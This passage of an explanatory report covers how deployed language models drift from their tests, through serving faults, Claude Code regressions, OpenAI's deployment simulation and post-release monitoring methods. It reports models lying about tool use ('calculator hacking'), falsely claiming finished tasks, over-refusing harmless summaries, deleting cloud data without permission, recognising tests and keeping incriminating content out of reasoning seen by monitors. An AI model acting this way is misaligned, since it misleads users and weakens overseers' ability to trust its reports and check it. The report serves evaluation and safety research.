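Anthropic found specific bugs and could reproduce at least one of them in isolation, which is unusually good evidence that serving faults can make answers worse. It is much weaker evidence of how much worse the answers got, because the 16% is the share of requests that reached the wrong servers, not the share that got a bad answer, and Anthropic gives no failure rate for any of the three faults.

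### Code that passes alone and fails inside the model

The top-k bug depended on the surrounding operations, so a test of the top-k operation alone could easily have passed. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with *kernels*, small programs that each carry out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. Language models can now write kernels, and developers usually test each kernel on its own, with made-up inputs, for correct results and speed.

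One kernel in the study was substantially faster than the original when tested alone but made the full model slower. In the separate test, each kernel first had to fetch its inputs from slow memory. Inside the model, the previous layer had only just produced those inputs, so they were still in fast memory. Invented timings show how this can reverse the result:

| | Original kernel | New kernel |
|---|---|---|
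| Fetching inputs from slow memory | 1.2 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Calculation | 0.8 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Total when tested alone | 2.0 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Total inside the model, with inputs in fast memory | 0.8 ms | 1.0 ms |

The new kernel saves time only on fetching, which the full model hardly needs.

A kernel can also pass a correctness test despite a memory error, such as reading slightly past the end of its input. In a separate test, the program can often access the neighbouring memory, so the read returns some value and the kernel keeps running. In the full model, that memory may be inaccessible, and the program crashes. Engineers would notice a crash, but if the stray value were used in the calculation, users could get wrong answers with no error message.

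Other kernels speed up only part of the work. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (*prefill*), then writes its answer one token at a time (*decode*). Zeng and colleagues describe an attention kernel that works only when there is more than one new token to process, so it speeds up prefill but not decode. If prefill takes 0.2 seconds of a 4-second answer, making it twice as fast saves the user 0.1 seconds.

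Their remedy is to put each new kernel into the full model and accept it only if the results are correct there and the whole workload gets faster by a set margin. With this method, all ten language models they tested ran 1.24 to 33 times as fast as with PyTorch's standard, unoptimised way of running a model, on both kinds of GPU. For attention, expert-written kernels were still faster in some cases.

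The study explains how these failures happen but doesn't count how many kernels fail this way. Each model ran on a single GPU, whereas a commercial service may split a model across many chips and serve many customers at once, which gives a kernel more ways to behave differently.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had become worse. This time the causes were in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

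On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company made high the default again.

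Anthropic's tests had detected this loss of quality before the release. The company weighed speed against quality differently than many of its users did, so a more sensitive test wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can refer back to why it made an edit. A cache saves the system from reprocessing the conversation on every turn, but if a user is away for long enough, the system deletes the cached copy and has to process everything again. Anthropic therefore decided to remove old reasoning when someone returned after more than an hour, so that there would be less to process. The software was supposed to do this once, but it did it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning.

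Suppose a user takes a long break after turn 10, and the model writes one block of reasoning per turn. At turn 30, the model was meant to have the blocks from turns 10 to 29, but the bug left it with only the block from turn 29. It still had the edits but not the reasons for them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software deleted even the reasoning from the current task.

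The constant deletions also kept the cached text from matching the conversation, so the system had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which few tests imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

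Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had access to the other code repositories involved, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. One bug is too little evidence to say how often such reviews would help.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it added a length limit to the system prompt because the new model tended to write a lot. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

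A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the evaluation measured a pass rate that fell from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version of the prompt to detect the drop reliably. Running the same tasks with both versions reduces that number, but a team with only a few hundred tasks could still miss the drop. But a team that runs many evaluations should expect one or two to fall by chance. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely, but Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many others showed no change.

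Because the three changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its staff and evaluations didn't reproduce the problems.

The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will test changes that might reduce quality for longer and release them gradually. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

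### When developers can't ship the version the vendor tested

Product developers sometimes can't use the version of a model that was tested to produce a published score. Apple lets developers use a language model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the customer's device. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) point out in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* that Apple's technical report gives results for a private version with an *adapter*, a set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task such as summarising. Developers get only the general model without the adapter, so even the weights differ from those tested.

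The researchers tested the general model through the interface that developers use. It gave confident made-up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist, compared with 7% to 26% for three other small models. It also refused 57 of 310 harmless summary requests (18%), while the others refused none. Apple's more permissive safety setting made almost no difference. But when the model did write a summary, it stuck to the source text more often than any of the others.

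An app can't easily filter out the wrong answers, because the model reports a confidence of about 99% whether it is right or wrong. The researchers also trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could observe, including the answer's length and how cautious its wording was. Its AUC for telling confident right answers from confident wrong ones was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

Pandey and colleagues couldn't test Apple's private version, so they don't know how much worse the public one is. They don't dispute Apple's results. They also didn't record exactly which version of the model they tested, and a software update can change it. Their comparison with other models is less certain than their results for Apple's because the others ran on remote servers.

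A developer can reduce a model's errors without access to its weights by changing the software around it. In one experiment, researchers asked a model each question five times and accepted an answer only if the attempts agreed well enough. On a set of 103 factual questions, accuracy among the accepted answers rose from 43% to 83%. But the system answered only 28% of the questions, and each question took five times as much computation on the user's device.

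## How a failure rate can be forecast before release

Ordinary test suites are a poor basis for forecasting how often users will see a new model fail, because they are narrow, deliberately hard and often recognisable as tests.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Narrow coverage can hide a failure completely. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this new kind of misbehaviour *calculator hacking*, and wasn't tracking it when it appeared.

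Tests do exist for familiar failures, but their results are on a different scale from live rates. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues give GPT-5.4's results on them along with its later rates in ChatGPT:

| Category | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies in production | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
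| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |

The ratio of the test failure rate to the production failure rate varies widely between categories and changes from one model to the next, so a team can't rely on a fixed ratio to forecast production failures. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, unsafe sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the challenging prompts but rose by two thirds in production. For extremism, the test failure rate was 0% for all four models in the study, while the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

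### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise a test by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asking it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also used a separate monitor to look for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how the developer grades or oversees the model.

| Source of the record | GPT-5.2 classified it as a test | Metagaming |
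|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.9% | 1.5% |

In each of the six groups of traditional evaluations, the model classified between 98.9% and 100% of the runs as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. In most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

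A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. On the AIME problems it rarely did, and the right answer to a mathematics problem is the same whether or not the model recognises the test. Recognition matters much more in a test of honesty, where a model might behave well only because it expects someone to check. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

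For the simulated traffic in the table, the researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.2 and had the same model write the last reply again. On average, GPT-5.2 judged these replayed conversations to be about as test-like as real ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* overstates this by saying that the model doesn't realise it is in a test.

The average rate of test recognition could also be low even if a model recognises the conversations that matter most as tests. If serious misbehaviour is possible in one conversation in 1,000, recognising all of those as tests would raise the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A reader of the forum post by Williams and colleagues asked what kinds of situation make a model mention a test, and whether they overlap with the situations that interest safety researchers. Someone replied that one trigger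 is a tool returning an error or a file changing unexpectedly.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls the replay method *deployment simulation*. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, the researchers started from conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2 and followed these steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the old model's traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
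2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, then freeze it.
5. Use the share of replies that each grader flags as the forecast.
6. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The random draw in the first step means that common requests appear often and rare ones seldom, as they do in live use, so the forecast needs no conversion. If a grader flags 50 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that figure. Freezing the graders ensures that a new definition of failure can't create or conceal a difference between forecast and outcome. (The grader can still make different mistakes on different models.)

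The method simulates only one reply from the new model, in a conversation whose earlier replies came from the old one. It doesn't simulate the user's response to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but the estimates didn't meaningfully improve.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out business accounts, developers' API traffic, coding sessions and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not hold for those uses.

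Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 concern the content of the model's replies, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers forecast all 20 for each of the three later releases. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but made the other two sets retrospectively.

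### How often the forecasts got the direction right

A team may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Challenging prompts exist for nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). The simulation's one miss was the rise in sexual content in GPT-5.2, which the challenging prompts also missed.

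The gap is partly due to extremism. Challenging prompts gave 0% for every model, so they predicted no change all three times, and the researchers counted each of these as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 of 10. In the 14 comparisons where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. So the simulation is better at detecting large changes, the ones a team most needs to know about, but this is based on a small number of cases.

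Across all 20 categories, including those with no challenging prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Whether the forecasts beat an assumption of no change

Forecasting the rate itself is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2 if the actual rate is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

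That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. Based on the rates that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87, and the median error is also about 1.5.

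So a fairer test is whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing will change. Here are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
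| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and a team that assumed no change would have missed a threefold increase. But in the last three rows, the simulation predicted an improvement and the model got worse.

The simulation's forecast was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. This makes sense because the previous rate is a very good forecast when little has changed, while the simulation adds errors.

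The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would do better on average. They scored each forecast with a logarithmic loss, the same kind that language models learn from:

```
loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N
```

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of failures among N real replies. The simulation's average loss was slightly higher than that of the no-change forecast, so the result did not support the hypothesis (p-value = 0.66). Common failures affect the loss most. Compared with the no-change forecast, the simulation did worse on fabricated facts by about as much as it did better on lying about tools, and it also did worse on calculator hacking, which made its average loss higher.

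A second registered hypothesis, that the simulation would outperform estimates derived from challenging prompts, had more support. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat this result as confirmation.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes. The figures above come from the April forecasts. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not reach statistical significance on either hypothesis.

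### Why the forecast for calculator hacking was so far off

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Either people had started using ChatGPT differently since the researchers collected the GPT-5.2 conversations, or the simulation didn't reproduce the live system. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 responded again to the openings of its own real conversations. The model and the openings were the same as in the real traffic, so any difference in the results must come from the simulated environment or from chance.

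The total error is then the product of two ratios:

```
forecast / actual = (simulated rate, old openings / simulated rate, new openings)
                  × (simulated rate, new openings / actual rate)
```

The first ratio measures the effect of changed inputs, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic test environment. These effects can cancel out. If changed inputs halve the forecast and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck.

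The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, which implies that the environment made the calculator-hacking forecast at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different sampling software from the live product's, which they have since addressed. As with Anthropic's serving faults, the same weights were running in a different surrounding system.

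Changed inputs mattered less than one might expect, but all these releases were versions of one product, a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the same may not hold after a big change in what the model can do. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent traffic would probably give better forecasts.

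The audit for new misbehaviour did better on calculator hacking. A test on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations showed that it would have found the behaviour before release. But the test was retrospective and covered only one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence about how many subtler problems the audit would miss.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The audit of real traffic found no new kind, as predicted. A kind that occurred in 3 in 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. This calculation assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears at least 10 times.

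### Comparing one simulation with another

OpenAI had already published forecasts of this kind for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It called the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It also noted that the forecasts cover only the model. Other safeguards block some bad replies before users see them, so the failure rate for users should be lower.

For the next release, OpenAI reduced the effect of the bias by simulating both the old and new models. Suppose the simulation catches only half of all failures. If the true rate rises from 20 to 30 per 100,000, the simulated rate will rise from 10 to 15, a 50% increase in both cases. The bias cancels as long as it is the same for both models, which it won't be if, for example, the new model relies more on a tool that the simulation reproduces badly.

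Using this comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies in mental-health conversations. It tested each category separately and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm each time. If 20 categories had not changed, such tests would still report up to two changes on average.

By then the simulation had improved. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonest and similar behaviour. But the company had changed the method so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version of the method had badly underestimated that behaviour.

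All these checks come from OpenAI, which supplied the models, the conversations and the graders. Outsiders can verify a developer's forecasts if it publishes them before release and keeps its method fixed long enough to score them.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents' tasks are harder to replay. A task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The team usually can't restore all of these to their earlier state, and an unreleased model with access to the live versions might do the damage the team is trying to forecast.

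Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to play the part of the tools. If the agent asks for a list of files, the simulator writes the list. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
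- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Perfect imitation would give 50%. But GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and the researchers had improved the prompts for both roles over eight rounds, so a different judge might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed. In OpenAI's tests of its next two models, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated continuation only about 42% of the time.

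In a forecast for coding agents, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI roughly checked this forecast by monitoring the model's use inside the company, and found increases similar in size to those predicted. However, it didn't make the forecast from the old model's traffic alone, because some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

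OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same comparison for the successor model. Over 54,218 simulated tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%.

That reduction is hard to interpret because Astra may have behaved better when it recognised a test. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The reduction therefore didn't come only from tasks in which Astra mentioned a test, but a model may recognise a test without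 mentioning it.

The monitor also judges misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. The monitor could therefore be flagging Astra less often partly because it misses more misbehaviour. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, so it probably did improve, though how much is uncertain.

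### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

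Forecasts from the public WildChat dataset were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use these forecasts to find large problems but not to choose between two similar models.

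Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. For dishonest and similar behaviour, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, but this difference could be due to chance. WildChat might also work less well for models from companies other than OpenAI, because its conversations come from people using ChatGPT.

### Shadow traffic

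A team can avoid some of these errors by testing the new model on current requests instead of old ones. With *shadow traffic*, the service sends a copy of each live request to the new model and stores the answer without showing it to the user. The new model can also run on the real serving stack, which would directly fix a fault like the one behind the calculator-hacking forecast, where the test used different software from the product.

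Shadow traffic still can't show how users would have reacted to the new answers, since they only see the old ones. If a customer asks a follow-up question, it will be about the old model's reply. When a customer asks an agent to book a flight, a shadow version with the same access as the live one would book a second seat. The team therefore has to block or simulate every tool that changes something, which may make the test less realistic. It must also pay to answer each copied request twice.

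### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Replaying ordinary traffic won't reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. By the rule of three, even a million replies with no failure are compatible with a failure rate of three in a million.

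Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for having done so. Suppose a classifier marks 0.1% of conversations as risky, and the new model fails in 10 of 100,000 replies to them. The contribution to the overall rate is

```
0.001 × (10 / 100,000) = 1 in 10 million
```

The team would need an ordinary random sample of about 100 million replies to find those 10 failures. But classifier errors can make the estimate too low. If the model also fails once in 5 million of the conversations that the classifier labels safe, the true overall rate is three times the estimate, and the team has no data that would reveal it.

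A team can also estimate the chance of a rare failure from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens. If a harmful answer consists of 10 particular tokens, and the model assigns each a probability of 0.2 given the tokens before it, the chance of that exact answer is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. The team can calculate this without seeing the model produce the answer. But most kinds of misbehaviour can take countless forms, and adding up their probabilities is much harder.

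A team can also extrapolate from the worst cases it finds. For example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts might have a one-in-10-million chance of causing a failure, the most dangerous of 1,000 a one-in-a-million chance, and the most dangerous of 10,000 a one-in-100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of a million prompts will have a one-in-1,000 chance. But the pattern could easily break if the new model has a tool that the old one lacked, because none of the old prompts would lead the model to misuse it.

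OpenAI has turned failures it observed in internal use of long-running agents into adversarial tests. It says models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in production. A team can use such tests to check whether a known failure has become less likely, but like the challenging prompts, they don't show how often it will happen in live use.

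## How teams detect the gap after release and find its cause

Forecasts can be wrong and offline tests can miss faults, so teams keep checking a new version once people are using it. The main methods take in different data and work at different speeds:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | Requests from a small share of users | Crashes, delays and error messages in the old and new versions | Small increases in wrong answers | Minutes to days |
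| A/B test | Users assigned at random to a version | The difference in a chosen outcome | Harm that the outcome doesn't measure | Days to weeks |
| Continuous evaluation | Fixed tasks sent through the live system | A pass rate over time | Kinds of request that aren't in the tasks | Hours |
| Human review | A random sample of real outputs | A failure rate, with examples | Rare failures and errors that reviewers can't check | Days |
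| User reports | Complaints | Examples of failures | Errors that users don't notice | Hours to months |
| Drift test | Recent inputs, without labels | An alarm if the inputs have changed | Errors that rise while the inputs stay the same | Hours to days |

### Canary releases and A/B tests

In a canary release, a team gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users and compares its crashes, delays and error messages with the old version's. If nothing looks wrong, the team raises the share in stages.

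Canary releases expose large faults faster than small ones. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 1,000 of them to the new version. If crashes jump from 0.1% to 5% of requests, the team will see about 50 on the first day instead of one. If wrong answers rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, the team needs about 43,000 graded answers from each version to detect the increase, which would take 43 days. Some faults, such as those that occur only when every server is busy, may never appear in the canary group. Anthropic's canary releases didn't catch its 2025 serving faults.

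Canary users can be unusual too, for instance if employees get the new version first. An A/B test avoids this by assigning users to the versions at random, so the groups differ only by chance. Teams usually assign whole users instead of single requests, because someone who gets both versions in one conversation can't give clean evidence about either. But one user's requests tend to resemble each other, which makes them less informative than the same number from different people. If each user sends m requests and the outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the team needs more requests by a factor of

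```
1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

With 50 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, and the 43,000 requests become about 254,000.

A/B tests take time, so teams are tempted to check the results every day. If two versions are identical and the team tests for a difference at the usual 5% level, a single look has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced looks at the growing data raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and twenty raise it to about 25%. A team that stops at the first significant result will therefore find many differences that don't exist. To avoid this, it can wait for the planned sample size or set a stricter limit for each look. For ten looks, a limit of about 1.06% each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, but a real problem then takes longer to confirm.

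None of this helps if the test measures the wrong outcome. GPT-4o's sycophantic update did well in A/B tests because users seemed to like it.

### Checks on the live system

A team can also run the same tasks through its public product every hour. If the pass rate falls, something in the system has probably changed, because the tasks haven't. (A website or tool that the tasks depend on may have changed instead.)

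The average pass rate can still hide a local fault. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, only about 4 of 500 test tasks will reach them, and the pass rate will barely move. The team would do better to send a full set of tasks to each group of servers and compare the pass rates.

Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, found a similar problem with languages. A digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution was asked 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, and scored 23.15 out of 24 on average. But its score differed between languages on 14 of the questions, by at least 3 points on five of them and by 9 on one. The automatic judge also rated some low-scoring answers "excellent" for risk. The pilot was small, and a difference in score isn't necessarily a failure, but an average so close to the maximum would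 have given the team no reason to look further.

Yan (2020), in *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, suggests having people review 1% to 5% of outputs every week or month. For a service with 100,000 requests a day, 1% is 1,000 outputs a day, which would take about 33 hours to review at two minutes each.

Teams can get more from a small number of human labels by combining them with an automatic grader. Suppose the grader flags 3.0% of 50,000 outputs. On a sample of 1,000 that people also check, it flags 3.2% and people find failures in 4.0%. The grader is 0.8 points too low on the sample, so the team adds 0.8 to its overall figure and estimates a failure rate of 3.8%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea over time and controls the risk of false alarms from repeated checks. In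 tests that included a language model answering questions, the method shortened the average time to an alarm. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates.

User reports are a poor measure of how often a system fails, but they can reveal failures that no one had thought to test for. They are much more useful if the software records which version and server produced each answer. For example, a group of servers that handles 10% of requests would normally account for about 4 of 40 complaints. If it accounts for 30, engineers can check those servers first.

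### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A drift test compares recent inputs with a reference set and needs no labels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests on images. The best one used the outputs of the classifier that was already in service. For a classifier with ten classes, it works like this:

1. Run the classifier on reference images, such as the validation set, and on recent production images. Keep the ten probabilities it gives for each image.
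2. Take one class at a time. For every possible cut-off, compute the share of images in each set whose probability falls below it, and find the cut-off where the two shares differ most. This largest gap is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*.
3. Convert each gap to a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same source.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10, or 0.005. Dividing by the number of tests is the *Bonferroni correction*. It keeps the chance of a false alarm from all ten tests together at or below 5%.

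For large samples of n and m images, the gap needed for an alarm is approximately

```
gap = √( −ln(0.005 / 2) × (1/n + 1/m) / 2 )
```

With 1,000 images in each set, the alarm threshold is 7.7 percentage points. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability below 0.2 for 70% of the validation images but only 60% of the production images, the 10-point gap sets off the alarm. With 100 images in each set, the threshold would be about 24 points.

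Rabanser and colleagues tried this on simulated changes such as noise, rotation and a shortage of one class. The test raised an alarm in 47% of cases with 100 production images and 79% with 10,000. It detected only 54% of small changes, even with 10,000 images.

Some of the changes the test detected were harmless. In one experiment, the reference images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. The test even detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

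To find out whether a change in inputs is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. People then label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and the team checks the original model's answers on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking every input, but it measures accuracy only on the most unusual inputs, not overall.

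Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested the difference between drift and harm more directly. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing any output, so the alterations could not have affected a diagnosis. A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm for all six alterations, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers changed the images themselves, for example by blurring or rotating them, the internal-feature monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%.

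The researchers also tried to predict how much each image change worsened the Brier score. The best predictor was the shift in the classifier's average output probability, while the internal features did no better than guessing the average harm. For two other measures of harm, AUC and F1 (which combines missed cases and false alarms), one of the internal-feature signals ranked best. The study is good evidence that an alarm alone doesn't establish harm, but it provides little evidence about hospital use because both classifiers fell below the minimum accuracy the researchers had set in advance.

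Errors can also rise without drift in the inputs. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and customers keep asking about it in the same words. If 5% of requests are about the refund period and the assistant keeps saying 30 days, the failure rate rises by 5 percentage points while the inputs and outputs look the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same problem in fraud detection, where criminals can change their methods without changing the statistics of the transactions. A fault in the serving stack can also cause errors on familiar inputs.

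Daily drift tests have their own repeated-looks problem. A team that tests 100 features every day at the 1% level should expect about one false alarm a day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, using a standard data set about income. One of the methods was the *population stability index*, or PSI, which sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share in each:

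```
PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)
```

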